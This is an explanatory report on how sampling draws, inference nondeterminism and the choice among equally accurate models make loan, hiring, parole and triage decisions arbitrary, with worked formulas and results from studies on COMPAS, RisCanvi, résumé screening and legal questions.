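# Arbitrariness in high-stakes decisions made from sampled model outputs

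## How a decision comes to depend on a draw or on the choice of a model

Lenders, employers and immigration offices use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a residence permit. When such a system turns people down, the reason is often something in their file, as most of them will suppose. But some would have been accepted if the office had run the same system on the same file again, because the output depends partly on a random draw. Others would have been accepted if the developer, long before they applied, had trained a slightly different model that makes no more mistakes overall.

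Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan of £8,000. She has savings and a clean repayment record, but started her present job only four months ago. The bank gives her file and its lending rules to a language model, and the model's output determines whether she gets the loan. A run is one execution of a decision system on one person's case. The bank does only one run on Joan's file, but if it did many, 70 per cent would end in approval and 30 per cent in refusal.

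### From a case file to a sampled output

A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The bank's software assembles Joan's file, the rules and the instructions into one text, and the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. A formula named softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a token *i* with score *z*ᵢ, the probability is

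*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the system can often choose.

Nothing random has happened so far. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. It can take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample by generating a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and looking up which token that number corresponds to. This random selection is the sampling draw. If "approve" has probability 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, a number below 0.7 gives "approve" and any other number gives "refuse". The decoder appends the token to the text and the model scores the vocabulary again, so a different token early on changes the probabilities of everything after it.

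Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work the formula through for a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps in a refund dispute:

| Next step | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

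Raising the temperature flattens the distribution without changing the scores, and the chance of a denial goes from roughly one in a thousand to about one in thirteen, with no change in the customer's case. Developers accept this because greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive and empty text, as ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* explains. That reason concerns the quality of prose and has no bearing on how a bank should allocate loans.

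Real systems rarely decide in a single token. Current models write out reasoning first, anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens according to OpenAI's guide for developers. With some of the newest ones the customer cannot switch this off: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject a request for no reasoning, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the same restriction. Joan's outcome therefore hangs on a long chain of draws. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the model opens its reasoning with her new job with probability 0.4, with her savings with probability 0.3, and with her repayment record with probability 0.3. After opening on the job it goes on to approve 40 per cent of the time; after either of the other openings, 90 per cent. Then

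*p* = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.70.

This *p* is Joan's favourable probability, the share of runs that would decide in her favour. Greedy decoding refuses her every time, even though 70 per cent of sampled runs approve her. The decoder takes the most likely opening, which is her new job, and then the more likely continuation, which is refusal. Some banks also can't switch to greedy decoding. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a developer sets.

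### Variation at temperature zero

The softmax formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so systems that accept a temperature of zero usually decode greedily instead. In theory the same file should then always give the same output, but this does not hold for hosted models, which a provider runs on its own servers for many customers at once. Anthropic warns developers that even at zero its results "will not be fully deterministic". Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran eight tasks ten times each on five hosted models with deterministic settings, and none consistently gave the same outputs.

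The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 and then adding another 4 gives 1,230, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,240. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and their order depends on factors unrelated to the file.

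Apart from random sampling, the main reason a model's output varies for the same input is how busy the server is, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study from the American AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one, which can slightly change the result. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gives identical results every time. That is hard to explain if the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers had often assumed. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, accept the study's diagnosis in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

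Engineers at Thinking Machines also measured the effect by asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. When the engineers substituted routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

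The hardware a model runs on can also change its output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. Under another configuration, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, and the text diverged from there. Rounding mostly changes the choice when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, but models that reason at length encounter many such near-ties.

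In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three generations of Nvidia chips and found that some outputs differed only because one model's standard template inserts the date into the prompt. Tests that ran past midnight therefore gave the model a different text, and the outputs diverged on up to 37.6 per cent of prompts that would otherwise have matched.

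So Joan's answer can depend on who else was using the server, or on the day the bank opened her file. Someone who knew every request on the server could in principle work out the result, but neither Joan nor the bank knows them, so for both the effect is one more element of chance. The effect persists at higher temperatures because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, and the decoder then samples from the shifted ones.

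### Equally accurate models that disagree

A second bank might instead of a language model use a scoring model that a developer trained on past loans and that returns the same score for the same file every time. Here the arbitrariness enters during development. The developer had to decide which past loans to include, which features to use (such as income or length of employment), what type of model to build, and how to split the data between training and testing. A random seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, typically determined the model's initial settings and the order of the training examples. Changing any of these gives a different model, often with practically the same accuracy.

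Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on this situation and give a formal definition. Two models *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equally good if they differ by no more than a stated tolerance on every performance measure in use. For accuracy the condition is

|Acc(*h*₁) − Acc(*h*₂)| ≤ *ε*.

Researchers call the set of equally good models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. When these models give conflicting predictions for the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity.

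Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people. Suppose each makes 100 errors on the same 1,000 past applicants, and 60 of these errors coincide. Each model then gets 40 people wrong whom the other gets right, so the two disagree about 80 people. Depending on the overlap, that number could range from 0 to 200. A developer cannot tell from the accuracy score which applicants the errors affect.

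Ganesh and colleagues call a developer's choice intentional when the developer understands its effect, as with a simpler model that staff can explain to customers, and conventional when the developer merely follows common practice. Their example of an arbitrary choice is the seed, because its effect on the model only becomes visible after training. A bank that uses a language model also faces arbitrary choices in wording and laying out a prompt. ICLR Blogposts collects experiments in which changing brackets or white space altered a model's performance.

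### A draw for each case, or one choice for everyone

Suppose that 70 per cent of the equally good models the second bank could have deployed would approve Joan, but the one it did deploy refuses her. Another choice of model could have changed her outcome, but no chance event takes place when she applies. Applicants with identical files get identical answers, and applying again will not help Joan unless the bank changes its model or her circumstances change. The first bank makes a fresh draw for each application, so two applicants with identical files may get different answers, and a refused applicant who applies again may be approved.

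Ganesh and colleagues borrow a comparison with a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. They argue that an arbitrary design choice is like that coin flip, except that the developer makes it while building the model. The first bank's system, by contrast, makes a random draw every time somebody applies.

The first bank could fix its decoder's seed so that repeating the run no longer changes the result, but Joan's outcome would still depend on that seed, which has no connection with her file. Hydari and Iqbal show that fixing the seed makes the output a deterministic function of the inputs, provided that the model, the text, the decoding settings and the arithmetic also stay fixed. But somebody has to choose the seed. Each possible seed makes a different deterministic decision system out of the same language model, and about 70 per cent of those systems would approve Joan. By choosing one,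 the bank does what the second bank did when it deployed one scoring model out of many.

If the decision is a single token and the software resets the seed for each file, it uses the same pseudo-random number for every applicant, so the seed sets the approval threshold for the whole bank. If the number is 0.85, the system refuses everyone whose favourable probability is 0.85 or lower, including Joan. If it is 0.10, everyone above 0.10 gets a loan. Long reasoning breaks up this pattern because the draws then act on different texts. Over many applicants, one would then expect different seeds to give systems of about the same accuracy, which makes them equally good models in the sense defined above.

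### One measure for runs and models

Because the two dependencies have the same form, one number can describe both. Let *p* be the share of runs, or of equally good models, that would decide in a person's favour, and take two of them independently. Both are favourable with probability *p*², and both unfavourable with probability (1 − *p*)². The first is favourable and the second unfavourable with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse order has the same probability. The chance that they decide the case differently, the disagreement rate, is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*). For Joan it is

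2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Self-consistency is one minus the disagreement rate, so hers is 0.58. The derivation assumes independent draws from a large pool. If the second bank had only ten candidate models, seven of them favourable, and compared two different ones, 21 of the 45 possible pairs (47 per cent) would disagree.

The disagreement rate peaks at 0.5 when *p* is one half and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. An applicant with a favourable probability of 0.02 has a rate of about 0.04. Joan's is a close case, meaning one whose favourable probability is well away from both 0 and 1. The rate alone is not enough to tell which way a case leans, since an applicant with *p* = 0.3 would also have a rate of 0.42. The bank cannot work out any of this from the one answer it sees in a single run. It would have to repeat the run about a hundred times to estimate Joan's *p* with a standard error below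 five percentage points.

A system can be highly self-consistent and still be inaccurate. Suppose Joan would repay the loan. The first bank's system is then right about her in 70 per cent of runs, while a system that refused her on every run would have a self-consistency of 1 and be wrong every time.

Statisticians divide a model's error into irreducible error, bias and variance, and Ganesh and colleagues use this division to show where predictive multiplicity fits. Textbook variance is a model's sensitivity to its training data. Predictive multiplicity can take the same mathematical form, with the variance measured across equally good models. For a yes-or-no decision, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or half the disagreement rate. In Joan's case, the variance is 0.21. Bias is error from a poor fit between model and data, and the same error can recur on every run. Irreducible error comes from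 facts that no file contains, such as whether Joan's employer will close next year. A bank could eliminate the variance without reducing the bias or the irreducible error.

ICLR Blogposts describes an experiment in which researchers gave a 100-question exam to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, at a range of temperatures. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, its accuracy stayed level while the wording of its answers grew more varied. Lower temperatures therefore made the answers more consistent but not more accurate.

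## How often equally accurate models disagree about a person

The second bank's model refused Joan, although 70 per cent of the equally good models would have approved her. Researchers estimate how many people are in her position by training or searching for many such models and counting their disagreements. The estimates range from 4 per cent of people to more than half, and much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers count.

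### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline model *h*₀, usually the one a developer would deploy, and consider every model whose error rate is at most *ε* higher. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these models contradicts the baseline:

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₕ **1**[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)].

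The sum runs over *n* people, *x*ᵢ is the file of person *i*, and **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set:

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*₀(*x*ᵢ)].

Ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Ambiguity allows a different model to contradict the baseline for each person, while discrepancy requires a single model to produce all the changes, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

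Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 people who differ in two yes-or-no features. The models are linear, meaning they add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

| Features present | People | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| Second only | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| First only | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
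| Both | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

No linear model can classify all four groups correctly. The four best models each misclassify a different group of 25 people. Model A misclassifies the people with both features and model B misclassifies those with only the first, so they disagree about 50 people despite being equally accurate. Every other pair also disagrees about 50, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. Whichever model the developer deploys, each of the 100 people would get the opposite answer from at least one of the other three, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent.

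Accuracy limits discrepancy, because the disagreements between two models cannot outnumber their combined errors. Marx and colleagues therefore get a maximum discrepancy of twice the baseline's error rate plus *ε*. The example reaches this maximum, at 2 × 25 = 50 per cent. The maximum would be little more than 10 per cent for a baseline that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but for one that is wrong a third of the time it would be about two-thirds, which offers little reassurance.

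Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, estimate self-consistency instead. They draw many random resamples of the training data and train one model on each. If *B*₁ of the *B* models say yes to a person and *B*₀ say no, that person's self-consistency is

1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)).

The subtracted term is the share of model pairs that disagree, so the formula is the finite version of 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). With 101 models, the formula gives 1 if they are unanimous and about 0.495 if they split 51 to 50. Each person gets their own value, whereas ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole dataset. Cooper and colleagues also don't require the models to be equally accurate, and use whatever models the training procedure produces.

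### The COMPAS figures

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the Rashomon effect to machine learning in 2001. According to Marx and colleagues, he was concerned that when several models fit the data equally well but imply different explanations of the outcome, it is unclear which explanation to believe. By the time Marx and colleagues studied the problem, lenders and courts were using models to make predictions about individuals, so conflicting predictions could change how someone was treated.

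Marx and colleagues' best-known results come from data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published the records in 2016 with its analysis of the tool, and researchers have trained their own models on them ever since. The results describe these models, not COMPAS itself. Marx and colleagues used 5,380 cases with 18 features to predict rearrest for any crime. For each person, they used a solver to search for the most accurate linear model whose prediction for that person differed from the baseline model's. The person counted towards ambiguity if that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the baseline's.

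The ambiguity was 44 per cent and the discrepancy was 17 per cent. The baseline misclassified 32.7 per cent of people, so in theory the discrepancy could have been as high as 66 per cent. Across eight recidivism datasets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 models as an ordinary developer might, by varying the settings of logistic regression, a standard method. This gave an ambiguity of only 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent on the same data. Varying the settings this way can therefore reveal disagreement but cannot rule it out.

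Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, on resampled COMPAS data. About half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18 among the models. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, meaning the models were about evenly divided. Cooper later gave this share as about 20 per cent in a doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Each resample leaves out about a third of the training cases, so changing only the seed might have produced less disagreement. Disagreement also depends on the dataset. On Old Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

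### Prison releases in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool, since 2009. It rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk, and staff consider the rating when they advise on parole and sentence conditions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built possible replacements for RisCanvi and measured how much these disagreed.

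Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended, which was difficult because some people return to prison for a crime committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into an algorithm and corrected it until its labels fully matched those of researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice. The dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each. In 39 per cent of cases, the person went back to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. The models were trained on releases up to 2018 and tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

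The models are scoring systems simple enough to work out by hand. Each feature carries a whole number of points, and the model predicts reoffending if the total is above a threshold. No feature could have negative points, so progress in rehabilitation never raised anyone's score. A solver looked for the most accurate scoring system from ten random starting points. It then searched among systems of nearly the same accuracy for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With a tolerance of one percentage point in accuracy, this produced 78 models.

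Singh and Castillo also worked out how badly such a pool could disagree in the worst case. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, the other *K* − *r* are right, and *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree. For a given number of errors, the average disagreement is highest when the errors fall as evenly as possible across people, and lowest when the models all err on the same people. Average self-consistency is therefore at least

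1 − [*μ*(*K* − *μ*) − *δ*(1 − *δ*)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2],

where *μ* is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and *δ* is the fractional part of *μ*. Take ten models that are each wrong about 30 per cent of people. Then *μ* is 3 and *δ* is 0, and in the worst case 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree about every single person, which leaves a guaranteed agreement of 53 per cent. For 78 models with an error rate of 35 per cent, about that of the study's basic scoring systems on the 2019 releases, the guarantee is 54 per cent.

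The actual pool did far better. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person in the test set 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people, even though the points they gave to the same feature varied widely. Their errors largely overlapped, and they disagreed mainly about people whose totals were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo conclude that many equally good models can exist without severe predictive multiplicity.

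For the remaining 30 per cent or so, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any model in the pool, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Compared with the basic scoring systems, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risks from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent.

All 78 models came from one search procedure and satisfied the same extra requirements, which Singh and Castillo suggest may have reduced the disagreement. Unlike Marx and colleagues, they also did not search, person by person, for a model that would reverse the prediction. Adding such models could have raised the share of people with conflicting predictions, but not lowered it.

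### Forty models that differ only in their seed

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the random seed. They made 40 versions of a language model for detecting toxic posts by fine-tuning it (training it further on a specialised dataset) with the same data and settings but a different seed each time. They dropped five versions that performed too poorly compared with a publicly available reference model and ran the other 35 on four collections of texts.

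At least two of the 35 models disagreed on 34.2 per cent of the texts, and the average pair disagreed on 8.3 per cent. Gomez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second language model, keeping 16 of 20 versions. At least two of these disagreed on 23.9 per cent of the texts, and the average pair disagreed on 6.9 per cent.

Developers deliberately made several of these collections difficult by including implicit insults or texts written to fool a classifier. The reference model was right about 83 per cent of the texts in one collection and only 58 per cent in another, so the models would probably disagree less often about ordinary posts. But difficulty only partly explains the disagreement, because all the human annotators had agreed on the label for some of the texts that divided the models.

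### Why the same disagreement can look large or small

Gomez and colleagues describe arbitrary decisions as "rampant", while Singh and Castillo describe predictive multiplicity as limited. Their measurements are nearly the same:

| Models | Cases with any conflict | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Castillo, 78 scoring systems | about 30% | 9% |
| Gomez and colleagues, 35 versions of the first model | 34.2% | 8.3% |
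| Gomez and colleagues, 16 versions of the second model | 23.9% | 6.9% |

Singh and Castillo emphasise the average, and Gomez and colleagues the share of cases with any conflict at all. These two measures can differ by much more than they do here. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove that *m* models, each with error rate *e*, can give conflicting predictions for a share of people as high as *m* × *e*, up to everyone. For example, if 20 models are each wrong about a different 5 per cent of people, any two of them agree about 90 per cent of people. Yet exactly one of the 20 is wrong about each person, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent. With ten of these models, the ambiguity would be 50 per cent, and any two would still agree about 90 per cent of people.

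Adding models can raise ambiguity but never lower it, because one dissenting model is enough for a person to count. In the example, 19 of the 20 models agree about each person, so everyone's favourable probability is either 0.95 or 0.05, and neither is close to even. The 44 per cent for COMPAS therefore does not estimate how many people face roughly even odds. The figure of nearly a quarter from Cooper and colleagues is closer to such an estimate, although it comes from a different type of model.

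Averages can also understate how much models disagree about some people. In Catalonia, the average disagreement of 9 per cent combines zero for the 70 per cent of people on whom all models agree with about 30 per cent for everyone else. For that second group, models disagree on average as often as they would if they were split 82 to 18, and for some people they must be more evenly split.

The appropriate measure depends on who wants to know and why. A bank about to update its model might want the discrepancy, which is the largest number of customers whose outcome the change could reverse. If Joan wants to know whether any defensible model would have approved her, she needs the search used to calculate ambiguity. If she wants to know how much her refusal depended on the choice of model, she needs her own favourable probability, which no figure for the whole dataset can supply. *Using predictive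 multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring the conflict between models for each individual. This works with any type of model, because the developer only has to retrain it.

### How much accuracy counts as equal

The number of models that count as equally good depends on the tolerance, *ε*. A larger *ε* lets in more models, so ambiguity and discrepancy can only stay the same or rise. Models can disagree even at a tolerance of zero, as the four in the first table do. Marx and colleagues advise against setting the tolerance to zero, because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better in use.

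A tolerance of one percentage point is not generous by that standard. The COMPAS test set had roughly 1,080 people. If two models disagree about 17 per cent of them, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A one-point gap could easily be luck, so it would not give a court good evidence that the apparently better model was better.

Tolerances from different studies are not always comparable. Marx and colleagues measure theirs in percentage points of error, whereas Gomez and colleagues use a percentage of the reference model's error. For a model that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, Gomez and colleagues' tolerance of 1.6 per cent would be only about a third of a percentage point. Results also depend on the performance measure. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) found that ambiguity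 and discrepancy among models that output probabilities changed considerably depending on whether a model had to come close to the best in training loss, in ranking people by risk, or in matching its probabilities to actual frequencies.

*Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) shows that the way researchers set the tolerance can reverse the usual trend, in which models disagree more on harder prediction tasks. Researchers normally set the cut-off relative to what is achievable on each task, so a harder task gets a more lenient one. But suppose a developer compares two versions of a dataset, with missing values filled in differently, and accepts any model with an error rate below 20 per cent on either. Fewer models will pass on the version where the outcomes are harder to tell apart, so ambiguity will tend to be lower there. In an experiment on predicting income, the method of filling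 in missing values moved multiplicity from 14 to 24 per cent.

A smaller set of equally accurate models can disagree more than a larger one. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) examined pools of 100 neural networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the accuracy tolerance than varying the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more.

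### How a fairness rule can increase disagreement

Conflicting predictions sometimes affect some groups more than others. When Marx and colleagues predicted rearrest for violent crime from the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 72.9 per cent for African-Americans and 37.2 per cent for Caucasians. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also reports that earlier research found disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups. But when Cooper and colleagues trained random forests on COMPAS data, self-consistency was practically identical across racial groups, and differences between groups were rare in their other experiments. The disparity seems to depend on the outcome being predicted, the model and the measure.

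A developer might respond by requiring similar error rates for each group. Long and colleagues give an example where this extra requirement, contrary to what one would expect, enlarges the set of acceptable models and so increases the conflict between them. In the example, a model predicts yes or no by comparing a single number with a threshold. Without a fairness rule, a threshold of zero gives fewer errors than any other. The developer then limits the gap between two groups, defined as the average of the difference in their true positive rates and the difference in their false positive rates. The gap at zero is 0.15 and the limit is 0.1, which rules out the best model. Two of the thresholds that comply tie for the fewest errors.

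For a bank, this might rule out a cut-off of 600 points on a credit score and leave 580 and 620 as the best alternatives. An applicant with 600 points would get the loan with the 580 cut-off but not with the 620 one. The two cut-offs are equally accurate and equally fair by the chosen measure, so the bank has no reason to prefer either on those grounds.

The rule excluded models, as expected, but one of them was the best model. The developer therefore now judges the others against a lower standard, which two of them meet. If the bank had initially set a maximum error rate high enough to admit both 580 and 620, both models would have been in the set from the start, and the fairness rule could not have increased the ambiguity.

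Long and colleagues found the effect in real data too. They trained random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the seed, and the models mostly agreed. After they applied a standard method for reducing the gap between groups, predictions remained consistent for about half the students, but for 20 per cent they were comparable to a coin flip. In data on Brazilian college entrance exams, fairness methods reduced the gap from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A developer who checked only the gap and the accuracy would miss that, with two of the methods, the scores of half the students varied much more from seed to seed than before.

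The size of the effect depends on the method. Another method that Long and colleagues tried on the Brazilian data produced models that agreed on 90 per cent of students. In their review of the field, Ganesh and colleagues cite evidence that combining several models can often reduce the conflict without giving up the fairness. Singh and Castillo had selected their 78 models from Catalonia for small gaps between groups, and those models agreed 91 per cent of the time.

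## How often the same system decides the same case differently

The 0.7 probability that the first bank decides in Joan's favour is invented. Researchers estimate real probabilities by giving a decision system the same case several times and counting how often the outcome changes. They report changes in anywhere from less than 1 per cent of cases to about half, partly because studies define "the same case" differently.

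The bank could send the model the same text again, which is a pure rerun. It could list the permitted answers as "refuse or approve" instead of "approve or refuse", or change the order in which it presents Joan and the other applicants for ranking. Joan could have described the same facts in other words. The bank could also change its procedure, such as by having two models discuss her file instead of one assessing it alone. Only a pure rerun isolates the effects of random sampling and rounding differences between runs. Results from the other changes also include these effects, because the model has to run again.

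### Reruns of the same résumé

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, took 200 LinkedIn job postings and created a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé for each, giving 600 pairs of posting and résumé. The borderline résumés covered about 60 per cent of the required skills. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 then decided which applications should advance to a human recruiter.

Gao and Jiang compared two procedures. In the one-call procedure, the model reads the posting and the résumé together and gives two scores between 0 and 1, one from the employer's perspective and one from the candidate's. The application advances if the scores average at least 0.75. In the two-agent procedure, one copy of the model sees only the posting and asks questions, and another sees only the résumé and answers them. After up to twelve rounds, a fixed rule turns their scores into a decision.

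Each procedure ran three times on 191 borderline pairs. A case is mixed if it advanced in one or two of the three runs. In a mixed case, two of the three comparisons between runs show a disagreement, so the disagreement rate is two-thirds of the share of mixed cases.

| Model and procedure | Runs in which the application advanced | Mixed cases | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one call | 4.5% | 2 (1.0%) | 0.7% |
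| GPT-5.5, two agents | 26.2% | 28 (14.7%) | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call | 6.5% | 5 (2.6%) | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, two agents | 16.1% | 21 (11.0%) | 7.3% |

The one-call procedure looks far more stable, but much of the difference comes from its cut-off of 0.75. Few borderline applications score near that value, so small variations in the score rarely change the decision. Gao and Jiang also applied a cut-off of 0.59 to the same stored GPT-5.5 scores, which produced as many successful runs as the two-agent procedure, and the number of mixed cases rose from 2 to 15. At the least stable cut-off it was 36, or 18.8 per cent. An employer can therefore greatly increase the number of applicants whose outcome depends on chance just by moving the cut-off.

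The rates are also averages over many applicants whom the system always rejects. Of the applicants whom the two-agent procedure advanced at least once, it rejected 44 per cent in another run when using GPT-5.5 and 51 per cent when using Claude Opus 4.7.

Gao and Jiang then took the cases that had advanced in all three runs and ran them three more times. With two agents, 45 of 56 advanced in every new run. With one call and the lower cut-offs, 60 of 71 did. The others failed to advance at least once, which is not very surprising, since an applicant with a 50% chance of advancing in each run has a one-in-eight chance of advancing three times in a row.

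GPT-5.5 wrote the résumés, and nobody knows which of the fictional applicants would have done the job well. The 191 pairs come from the one-third of résumés that Gao and Jiang designed to be borderline, so the rates would probably be lower for an ordinary pool of applicants.

### Reruns in triage, credit and law

Some systems rarely change their decisions. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read short descriptions of 499 emergency patients and assigned each an urgency level twice, at temperature zero. The level changed for 2 patients, by one step. The evaluation of *ALLMTS* (2026), a triage system that works through a written medical guideline, used ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. The system was right on all ten runs in 47 scenarios, while a language model with web search changed its answer at least once in 13. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because ten runs give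 a decision more opportunities to change than two.

A repeatable system can still be useless. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes five reruns of 32 real credit applications on small open models. The lender had denied 12 of these applications, referred 10 and approved 10. Some set-ups were reasonably repeatable but gave almost every applicant the same answer.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) took 500 questions from US federal appeals on which the judges had split, and asked three models each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners across the 20 runs on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are of historical interest.

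The study also suggests that a case can be close for one model and not for another. A model's stability on a question was only weakly correlated with that of the other models (0.12 to 0.18). All the questions had divided human judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine in ten of them. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; the model had weighed the arguments differently each time.

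### The order of candidates and options

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four open-weight models pairs of résumés in which one candidate had more of the relevant qualifications. All four picked the stronger candidate more often when that candidate's résumé came second, and two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when it came first.

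Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found the opposite advantage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked groups of four applicants for jobs, loans or emergency treatment. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average, equivalent to one in nine moving up one place. This effect is small, but the estimate is about twice the largest effect of race in the same rankings, though the difference between the two could be chance.

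An order effect can disadvantage the same people every time, unlike the random variation from sampling. If an employer always lists candidates alphabetically and the model favours the first one listed, Adams has an advantage over Young in every run. Assessing applicants one at a time removes this problem, but the prompt must still list the permitted answers in some order, which could also affect the decision.

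### Different words for the same facts

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used real complaints about banks and other financial firms from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. The styles combined two age groups, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Three systems then chose no action, a correction without payment, or money. Two were the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of text.

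Jev's probabilities make it possible to compare several sources of change on one scale. If "no action" falls from 70 to 60 per cent and the other options gain those ten points, the shift is ten points.

| What differed between two scorings of a complaint | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 points |
| Options in reverse order | 5.8 points |
| Wording, with the same assigned style | 9.1 points |
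| Wording and assigned style | 9.2 points |

Rewording changed the probabilities more than four times as much as rerunning with the same wording. Whether the two versions imitated the same kind of person made almost no difference.

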